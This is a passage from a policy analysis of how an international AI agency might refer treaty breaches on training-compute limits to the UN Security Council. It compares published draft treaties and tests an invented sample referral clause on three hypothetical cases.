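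- The measures should remain in force until the breach has ended, even if the rest of the agreement expires first. Otherwise the accused state can try to wait them out.
- The agency's permanent staff should monitor compliance. A separate panel needs appointments and renewals, and each of these gives an opponent another chance to stop it.
- The parties should promise not to challenge the measures under trade agreements. A binding Council embargo overrides such agreements under Article 103 of the Charter, but an embargo based only on an AI treaty does not.

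A treaty that already provides for an automatic export ban could deal with such arguments, and with expiry, in two sentences:

> No claim about another party's conduct shall delay the export ban. The ban remains in force until the state has admitted the inspectors, even if this agreement expires first.

Finally, the treaty could require parties that sit on the Council to vote for putting a referral on the agenda. If the Council had adopted nothing after 14 days, each would also have to explain its inaction publicly and say what it would support instead. This duty to explain should cover abstentions, because they can also defeat a resolution. States have made promises about their conduct in the Council before. More than 100, including France and the United Kingdom, have signed a voluntary code promising not to vote against credible Council action to stop mass atrocities. A government could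 satisfy the duty to explain with a few empty sentences, but other states and its own public would at least have a position to criticise.

### When the accused state is a permanent member

The fallbacks are different if the state that broke the limit is the United States or China. The next table applies if that state has joined the AI treaty and has no veto in the agency.

| Fallback | Can the accused permanent member block it? | Probable pressure on it |
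|---|---|---|
| Agency penalties | No, if enough other members agree | Low, unless it needs something the agency controls |
| General Assembly report and debate | No | Political only; any embargo would be voluntary |
| Measures under the AI treaty | No, but it can withdraw or refuse to join | High if its suppliers comply |
| Snapback in the Council | Only when the Council first adopts the mechanism | Uncertain, because it could obstruct the committee |
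| Duty to explain | No, though it can answer evasively | Low |

Snapback could restore Council sanctions even against a permanent member. If that member had earlier accepted the mechanism, it could not veto the return of sanctions, because another permanent member could veto any resolution to continue the relief. But Russia and China paralysed the Iran sanctions committee even though neither was the accused, and a permanent member that was itself the accused would have even more reason to do so.

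The effect of export measures under the treaty would depend on who supplies the targeted country. China still relies in part on foreign chips and chipmaking equipment, but the United States already restricts its access to both, so a treaty embargo would add less than it would against a country that can buy them freely. The United States designs most of the leading chips but depends on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments rely on American military protection and would hesitate to enforce an embargo against the United States. If the treaty obliged them in advance to enforce it, they could find it harder to hesitate, though probably not by much.

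The penalty most likely to worry either power is that its rival would stop observing the limit too. The law of treaties already lets parties suspend an agreement in response to a material breach, without a Council vote or help from suppliers. But suspension could restart the race that the treaty was supposed to prevent, perhaps because of a mistaken finding.

Drafters could contain that danger by allowing only a limited response. Once the board found a violation, a rival could match the excess training compute that inspectors had established, but not exceed it, and would have to keep its own data centres open to inspection. Its permission would end once inspectors confirmed that the violator had stopped the prohibited work. Two large training runs above the limit would still be worse than one, so the board should first give the violator a short period to pause.

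## How existing proposals for an AI agency deal with the Council

Researchers have published several draft treaties to limit dangerous AI. The drafts' articles on disputes and enforcement borrow heavily from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but mostly leave out the requirement that an agency report violations to the Security Council. Governments have been even less specific. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries called for an international AI institution without mentioning the Council, and two days later the United States told the Council that it rejected global control of AI.

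### An agency with the permanent members but no veto

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligence (an AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website includes a model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and create an International Superintelligence Agency. Its drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law" and expect governments to rewrite the text.

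The agency's Executive Council would have almost the same composition as the Security Council. Article III of the draft gives it fifteen seats, five for the Security Council's permanent members and ten for elected members serving two-year terms. But no member has a veto, and most decisions, including a decision to inspect a suspected site, need only a majority. If all fifteen members voted, the five permanent members could not block an inspection even by voting together. They also could not stop the Executive Council by boycotting it, because the ten elected members would be exactly the two-thirds needed for a quorum.

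An accused permanent member could therefore lose the vote in the agency, although it could still veto any Security Council response. The draft does not require the agency to refer a case to the Security Council. If the Executive Council finds a violation, Article XI allows it to impose more monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. The draft's articles mention the Security Council only twice, once for the five reserved seats and once in a list of steps that should normally come before protective actions.

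The draft contains part of what a state would need to make a complaint. If the agency determines that a declared training run broke the treaty, it must give all parties enough information to judge for themselves, and any of them could take that information to the Security Council. However, this duty covers only declared runs, and a state is more likely to go to the Council over a secret one.

### A consensus between the United States and China

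Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept much of this text in their proposed agreement of November 2025 but changed who decides. Their Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and may admit others. It needs consensus to act, including to approve a short-notice inspection. Each member can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which replaces the secretariat. The agreement also removes the conference of all parties.

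Either power could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. It could probably block a finding against itself too, since neither Article III nor Article XI takes away an accused member's vote. Scher and colleagues compare their Executive Council to the IAEA's board, but no member of that board has a veto. Because the Executive Council has two members and works by consensus, it is closer to a Security Council made up only of permanent members.

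There are serious reasons for this design. The United States and China lead in AI, and neither is likely to let other countries outvote it on its own security. A small body can also change the rules quickly. Each power would use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both, so neither would need a formal finding to know that the other was cheating.

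Other parties would get much less. A small state could raise a concern about American conduct, and the United States would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation was poor, the small state could ask the Executive Council for help, but the United States would have a veto there. The small state could still complain to the Security Council under the UN Charter, though perhaps without the technical body's evidence.

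The nearest thing to a referral clause is in the commentary on Article XI. Scher and colleagues cite the duty under the Chemical Weapons Convention to bring cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council, and add that their own Executive Council's recommendations "may be similarly escalated". Article XI itself does not say this, and the commentary does not specify who would escalate a case or when. The commentary also says that the convention's Executive Council can recommend collective measures, but that power belongs to the conference of all members. That conference was able to penalise Syria despite Russia's opposition, and the AI agreement has no equivalent.

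The design would work better against a smaller state. If the United States and China agreed that that state had trained a prohibited model, neither would be likely to veto a Security Council response, but they would still need the support of other members.

A modest change could make the agreement more useful when the two powers disagree. If they had not reached consensus within seven days of a complaint, the head of the technical body would be allowed to send the facts to the Security Council without a finding. The head would have some protection from retaliation, because dismissal appears to require consensus. But either government could block reappointment after the first four-year term.

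### Protective actions and the UN Charter

Both drafts let a party take protective actions on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to, even if the target is a state that never joined. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. Except in emergencies, the party should first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

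This makes the appeal easy to skip. The list only gives examples, so a government that had tried visa bans could claim to have done enough. It could also claim an emergency, since the drafts describe the threat as fast enough to require pre-emptive self-defence. The appeal's place in the sequence is also uncertain. In the agreement's text it comes before protective actions, but MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 lists it among the actions that Article XII authorises.

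The legal basis for using force is weak. Both drafts cite Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments accept that a state may act against an imminent attack, but a training run is not an attack, and the resulting system might never be used for one. Scher and colleagues also cite Chapter VII as precedent, but that chapter gives the Security Council the power to use force, so it supports going to the Council more than acting alone.

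Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council immediately, and its right to act lasts only until the Council has taken the necessary measures. The drafts require a public statement of the action's purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, but do not mention a report to the Council. The Charter's duty would apply anyway, but an AI treaty should repeat it and require the attacking state to give the Council its evidence, so that the Council can judge whether the threat was real.

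The parties would also promise not to treat proper protective actions as aggression. That promise could not bind a country outside the treaty or prevent the Security Council from finding a breach of the peace. In MIRI's version, the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States or China could probably veto a ruling against its own strike. Under the earlier draft, a majority could condemn such a strike.

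Scher and colleagues argue that states would take such measures with or without a treaty, and that written limits make abuse less likely. This is a reasonable case for limiting force, but it does not explain why involving the Security Council should be optional. One precedent they cite, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, also counts against their argument, because the strikes disrupted the IAEA's inspections and their treaty would depend on inspectors too.

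### An older draft with a duty to report

An older text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposes the strongest duty towards the Council. Every party would have to report to the Security Council whenever it suspects that an individual or group is developing or using highly dangerous AI, or trying to. The parties would also have to investigate credible threats. No agency would make the reports, because the treaty only commits its parties to negotiate the creation of one.

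This duty is broad and hard to apply. Suspicion alone triggers it, and the definition of dangerous systems includes any AI that poses "severe global or national security risks". A conscientious government might therefore send the Council many unverified reports. There would also be no inspectors to contradict a government that dishonestly reported nothing. A government could also argue that the phrase "individual or group" excludes its own military programme.

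Disputes between parties would go to negotiation or another peaceful method under Article 33 of the UN Charter. This involves the Council indirectly, because under Article 37, states that fail to settle a dispute likely to endanger international peace "shall refer it to the Security Council".

The table compares the three treaty texts.

| Draft | Who goes to the Council | Trigger | Veto in the agency | Fallback |
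|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Any party may appeal | Credible evidence of prohibited work towards superintelligence | None | Sanctions, surrender of hardware, protective actions |
| Scher and colleagues | Any party may appeal; the commentary also allows escalation of the Executive Council's recommendations | For an appeal, credible evidence of prohibited work; for escalation, a recommendation after a violation | The United States and China each have one | Sanctions, surrender of hardware, protective actions |
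| Miotti | Every party must report | Suspicion that an individual or group is developing or using highly dangerous AI | No agency yet | National plans to detect and halt dangerous development |

All three drafts also borrow the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which a state may leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The NPT requires three months' notice to the other parties and to the Security Council. The AI drafts require longer notice, six months in Miotti's and twelve in the other two, but not to the Council. Under Miotti's draft, the state would notify the UN Secretary-General as the treaty's depositary, and under the other two it would notify the agency. In 1993 North Korea's notice gave the Council a reason to act and a deadline. An AI treaty could restore the requirement to notify the Council by adding a few words.

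### Institutes, a joint laboratory and certificates

Other proposals rely less on a central agency. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under the treaty, developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

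Experts in such a network could order a pause much faster than diplomats at the UN could agree on one. But a network of national institutes would probably have no legal personality of its own, so it could not sign a relationship agreement with the UN. If a government let a company ignore the pause, another government would have to bring the complaint to the Council. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own countries. A government protecting a national company would then control the best evidence against that company.

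The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Tolga Bilge proposed in 2023, would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models using more than 10²³ operations, and would allow nobody to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. This would simplify the trigger for a referral, because any run above the lower limit outside the laboratory would be a breach, and inspectors would not have to show that the model was dangerous.

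Also in 2023, Robert Trager and co-authors suggested that an international organisation certify states that met its standards, and that certified states be required to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. A state that lost its certificate would face these restrictions without a Security Council vote.

### The September 2026 call for an institution

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland, with 19 other signatories, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They also called for mandatory testing of models before companies release them and for governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.

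The original list has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. It covers the European Commission and 20 countries:

- Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- Asia and the Middle East: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- Africa: Kenya and South Africa
- Elsewhere: Australia and Canada

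Other leaders could still endorse the call. The original list of signatories included no permanent member of the Council, but it did include Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, which held elected seats in 2026. The signatories therefore had three of the nine votes needed for any Council decision.

Convening states is a milder step than referring one of them to the Council. A model can cross a capability threshold without anyone breaking a rule, so no government would stand accused at the meeting. Under a treaty, convening states could work like the IAEA's duty to notify the Council of questions within the Council's competence. But the signatories did not specify who would convene states, whether the Council would be informed, or what would happen after the meeting.

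They also did not say how anyone would establish that a model had crossed a threshold. Scholefield and colleagues explain that small changes to a test's wording can alter the result considerably. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

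Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such evidence might satisfy Council members like those who thought the evidence for Russia's biological weapons complaint was too weak in 2022. A trial could take months, so an agency would have to run it well before a crisis. It would also have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials.

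### The Council's debate on 23 September

Two days after the call, the Security Council met to discuss AI, with France's foreign minister as chair. Arab News reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and a co-founder of Hugging Face briefed the members. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments would have to cooperate.

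The American representative, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that his government "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". According to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*, he urged each country to regulate AI for itself and warned that dialogue "in this forum and in others" must not drift towards global governance. His objection therefore covers both of the bodies that a referral clause would link, the Council and any new agency.

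American policy has changed before. In 2024 the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired a Council meeting on AI. Even the current administration accepts some exchange of information. Before President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, on 24 September, the two governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, and the United States announced a channel for this on 25 September. MIRI treats secure communication between the two governments as an early step towards its proposed agreement. But if the channel is private, the two governments could keep an incident from everyone else.

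China has sounded more favourable to international rules. At the Council's first meeting on the risks of AI, in 2023, China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse". In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Neither commits China to accept inspectors in its data centres or a vote on its compliance. Its opposition to the IAEA's referral of Iran suggests it would be cautious about a strong referral clause.

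Among the other permanent members, France has shown some interest. On 31 December 2025, it joined Denmark and Greece in supporting a joint statement on AI and international security initiated by Slovenia, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The statement acknowledged serious risks from irresponsible use of AI, but it does not commit the Council's other eleven members.

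On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Council for common methods of evaluating frontier AI. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press the request.

### Starting without the United States

While the United States holds this position, the Security Council will not create an AI inspectorate or endorse an agency's powers in advance, because either step would need an American vote or abstention. Governments that want an institution would have to found it by treaty and give it a referral clause that is useful even if the United States does not join.

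Members would have some leverage over a state that refused inspectors, because they could agree to withhold chipmaking equipment from it. MIRI points out that most AI chips come from factories that use machines made only by ASML, a Dutch company, and the Netherlands signed the September call. But the original signatories did not include Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, which are also essential to the chip industry.

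The agency could also inspect American companies' data centres on its members' territory. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has agreed to host a very large site for OpenAI. If inspectors found a prohibited training run there, the host government would be answerable under the treaty even though the United States had not joined. The United States could veto a response in the Security Council, so the members would need a penalty they could impose themselves.

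To make it easier for the United States to join later, the treaty could let a new member accept inspections at once but postpone the referral clause for a fixed period. Article 124 of the Rome Statute similarly allowed a state joining the International Criminal Court to exclude war crimes by its nationals or on its territory from the court's jurisdiction for seven years. France used this option when it joined and gave it up early, in 2008.

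A seven-year exemption from referral would be far too long for AI, but a two-year exemption might be tolerable if inspections began immediately. It should cover only formal referrals, and the agency would still inform the Council if a government turned inspectors away.

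## A sample referral clause, tested on three cases

The following clause is an invented example from an imaginary treaty. The treaty's annex bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations and requires states to declare any data centre with more than 1,000 H100 chips.

> 1. This article applies when the secretariat establishes that a Party has (a) not declared a data centre or training run that the annex covers, (b) not admitted inspectors within 24 hours, or (c) continued a training run after an order to pause it.

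The 24-hour limit comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and the list of facts replaces the IAEA Statute's undefined "non-compliance".

> 2. The secretariat shall report the facts to the Board and that Party within one day.

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute also begins with a staff report, but it tells the Director General only to send the report to the Board "thereupon", which has allowed delay. This paragraph therefore sets a fixed deadline.

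> 3. If delay could defeat this treaty's purpose, the Director-General may alert the Security Council at once. The alert must cite two independent pieces of evidence and must not allege a breach. The Board may comment on the alert but may not stop it.

This adapts the UN Secretary-General's power under Article 99 of the Charter, so that a slow or friendly board cannot hold back a warning.

> 4. When inspectors request entry, the operator shall preserve its records and keep the model on site. The Director-General may order a pause in training, which ends 14 days after inspectors enter unless the Board extends it.

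The pause is modeled on the Security Council's power to call for provisional measures under Article 40 of the UN Charter. Tying the pause to inspectors' entry prevents a state from waiting it out while keeping them outside.

> 5. Within seven days of the report, the Board shall hear that Party and decide by a majority of members present and voting, without that Party's vote, whether it has breached this treaty.

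Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars the accused state from voting on whether to stop an inspection. Extending that rule to findings would prevent a state from voting on its own case, which both Iraq and Syria did.

> 6. On the eighth day, the Director-General shall send the file to the Security Council, the General Assembly and all Parties, even if the Board has found no breach.

The recipients are the same as under Article XII.C, but the fixed date removes the separate vote for which Iran's referral waited 454 days.

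> 7. The file shall contain the evidence and its margin of error, that Party's reply, and the Board's reasons, but no model weights or training code.

The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires "relevant information and conclusions", and the exclusions reduce the risk that a referral leaks the dangerous model.

> 8. If the Security Council adopts no binding measures within 14 days of receiving the file, and the Director-General certifies that the conduct in paragraph 1 continues, all Parties shall stop supplying that Party with AI chips and cloud computing until the Director-General certifies that the conduct has ended. Two-thirds of the other Board members may lift the ban sooner.

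Like the snapback on Iran, the ban starts unless someone stops it, whereas the Council's 2013 promise of measures against Syria needed another vote.

> 9. If a state outside this treaty appears to host a run above the annex limit and does not admit inspectors within 24 hours, the Director-General shall notify the Security Council. The ban in paragraph 8 shall apply to that state 14 days later unless inspectors have entered.

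Article III.B.4 of the IAEA Statute requires a similar notice. This requirement does not depend on a breach, so a state cannot avoid it by staying outside the treaty.

### The three timetables

In each invented case below, training begins on day 0 and the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed. The state never admits inspectors, and the Council never acts.

| Step | Ordinary member, 20,000 H100s | Permanent member, 100,000 H100s | Non-party, 50,000 H100s |
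|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors request entry | Day 40 | Day 5 | Day 10 |
| Deadline passes; the Council receives an alert or notice | Day 41 | Day 6 | Day 11 |
| Last day for the board to vote | Day 48 | Day 13 | No vote |
| File goes to the Council and the General Assembly | Day 49 | Day 14 | No file |
| Supply ban begins | Day 63 | Day 28 | Day 25 |
| Run crosses the limit | Day 146 | Day 29 | Day 59 |

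### An ordinary member hides a data centre

Country A has joined the treaty and has no seat on the Council. It trains a model in an undeclared data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but might miss smaller ones. Country A's site is 20 megawatts, and analysts recognise its cooling equipment on day 40.

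Country A's allies could try to cancel the inspection. If the treaty copied the Chemical Weapons Convention, they would have 12 hours to get votes from three-quarters of the whole board, or 31 members on a board of 41. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part, so if both had seats, at most 39 members could vote.

Guards turn the inspectors away. On day 41 the secretariat reports the refusal, and the Director-General orders a pause and alerts the Council, citing the satellite images and the refusal. Country A ignores the order. Its allies could prevent a finding on day 48 by casting half the votes, but the file would still go to the Council on day 49. A permanent member could then veto sanctions, or seven members could defeat them by abstaining.

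If the Council does nothing, the supply ban begins on day 63, which is 83 days before the run crosses the limit. Lifting it requires the agreement of two-thirds of the other board members. The ban does not switch off chips that Country A already has, but the country cannot replace or add to them. A government that depends on imported chips would have a strong reason to settle.

The outcome would be worse with a smaller site. A data centre with 8,000 H100s would need 366 days to reach the limit, and satellites might never detect it. Sales records could help, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. If a whistleblower revealed the site on day 340, the ban would begin on day 363, three days before the run crossed the limit.

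### A permanent member refuses an inspection

Country B has a veto in the Council and has declared its data centre. On day 5 the agency's monitoring devices detect a large, unexplained run. Country B refuses entry, and the Director-General orders a pause and sends an alert on day 6.

Country B has no vote on the agency's board, which finds a breach on day 13. The file reaches the Council the next day. Country B can't stop the Council from meeting, because the decision to meet is procedural and can't be vetoed, but it can veto any sanctions. If another member proposed only an investigation, Country B would have a duty to abstain, which it would probably evade.

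The clause largely fails in this case. The supply ban begins on day 28, one day before the run crosses the limit. Cutting the 14-day wait to three days would bring the ban forward to day 17, but the installed chips would keep running. They would stop only if they were built to shut down after a set number of operations, which Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest, or to require weekly offline licences. If the agency refused to renew licences from day 6, they would all expire by day 13. Country B would know when it negotiated the treaty that such chips could be stopped, and might refuse them or make its own.

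*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) concludes from the nuclear regime that AI governance should include ways to prevent powerful actors from shielding themselves. The sample clause prevents this inside the agency but not in the Council. Even if the Council does nothing, the refusal is on record, along with a finding that Country B could not veto. Other governments can cite both if they stop supplying Country B or suspend their own obligations.

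Even this limited result depends on the treaty's rule for approving inspections. If Country B were the United States or China, it could block the inspection on day 5 under the consensus rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the agency would have no refusal to report.

### A non-party hosts a banned run

Country C never joined the treaty. A company from a member state rents 50,000 H100s there and starts a banned run. On day 10 a supplier tips off the agency, which asks Country C for access and gets no answer. The Director-General notifies the Council on day 11.

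The board does not vote on a breach, because Country C has no duties under the treaty. Council members that are parties to the treaty request a meeting, which takes place on day 13. The Council could use Chapter VII to order Country C to admit inspectors, but any permanent member could veto the order, including one whose company is doing the training.

If the Council does nothing, the supply ban begins on day 25, which is 34 days before the run crosses the limit. Country C might argue that the ban breaks a trade agreement, and the exporting governments would have to defend it under the agreement's national security exceptions. Again, the ban would not stop chips already installed.

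The company may be easier to reach than its host, because its home government is a party to the treaty and could order the company to stop. The annex should therefore cover runs that a member's companies carry out abroad. If the home government had not declared the run, the agency could then open a case against it under paragraph 1, and that government would have to answer to the board.

Controlling chip transfers beforehand would work better than either step. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and the agency's approval for each one. Transfers to countries outside the agreement face a presumption of denial. Under this rule, Country C would have had trouble acquiring 50,000 chips, and the referral clause would matter mainly for chips it had bought before the treaty or smuggled in.

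### What to look for in a draft

A reviewer can check any referral clause for five faults:

- **An undefined breach.** Words such as "serious", "grave" or "non-compliance" need a list of facts beside them. Two governments that read the same inspection report should agree on whether the trigger has been met.
- **No deadline.** Each step needs a number of days and a rule for what happens if someone misses it. "Promptly" is not a deadline.
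- **A second vote hidden in a promise.** Phrases such as "shall consider" and "shall take appropriate measures" usually conceal one. The reviewer should ask who still has to vote before anything happens.
- **A single point of veto.** This need not be a formal veto. A consensus rule has the same effect, and so does an official whose signature everyone must wait for. The sample clause has this fault, because the supply ban cannot start unless the Director-General certifies that the conduct continues. A drafter could let the chief inspector certify it if the Director-General has not decided within two days.
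- **Penalties that depend wholly on the Council.** The reviewer can cross out every sentence that requires a Council decision and read what is left. If only a report remains, a state with a friend among the permanent members has little to fear.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) outlines a graduated response. A state that breaks the rules would first have to correct the problem under closer monitoring. If it persisted, it would lose its certification, which would restrict its links to computing infrastructure under the agreement. "Serious or repeated" violations would go to a multilateral enforcement body. The loss of certification would penalize a state without requiring Council action. To turn the outline into treaty text, a drafter would have to define "serious" and limit how long a state could remain at each step. Under the outline, referral "could prompt" export controls, so the treaty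 would also have to specify whether these required another vote.

### Where drafters could reasonably differ

The most debatable part of the sample clause is that the supply ban can begin even if a majority of the board has found no breach, because lifting the ban takes two-thirds of the votes. This threshold makes it harder for the accused state's allies to lift the ban. But many governments would object to punishing a state that a majority had just cleared. They could let a majority finding of no breach cancel the ban, but the accused state would then have more reason to seek control of a majority of the board.

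A drafter might also require two-thirds of the board to approve a finding. That would make false findings rarer and give true ones more authority in the Council. Failing to reach that threshold would do less harm here than at the IAEA, because the sample clause sends the facts to the Council whatever the board decides.

Others would put the automatic measures in a Council resolution, so that they bind every UN member. Goldschmidt's proposed resolution for the IAEA would automatically authorise three steps after a finding of non-compliance. New Paradigms Forum's *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”* stresses that such a resolution would name no country in advance. An AI version could help most in the third case, if it also covered hosts outside the treaty. But any of the five permanent members could veto it, and a board might hesitate to make findings with such heavy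 consequences.

The sample clause also makes no exception for a data centre that has just been bombed. Adding one would be fairer to the state concerned, but some governments would exaggerate the danger to gain time.

Finally, drafters may disagree on whether shorter deadlines can keep up with growing computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between two countries that both keep adding chips. If the lagging country secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes two years into the pause, it needs only 5.74 months, because it has far more computing power by then. The figures are illustrative and assume, among other things, that compute doubles every six months.

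The sample clause takes 22 days from the secretariat's report to the supply ban, which fits within either period. But at Gan's assumed rate of growth, Country B's 100,000 chips would be equivalent to 1.6 million in two years, and its run would take less than two days instead of 29, which is too fast for any board to vote. A drafter who expected such growth might prefer to limit the number of chips, and the draft by Scher and colleagues allows its Executive Council to cap annual production.
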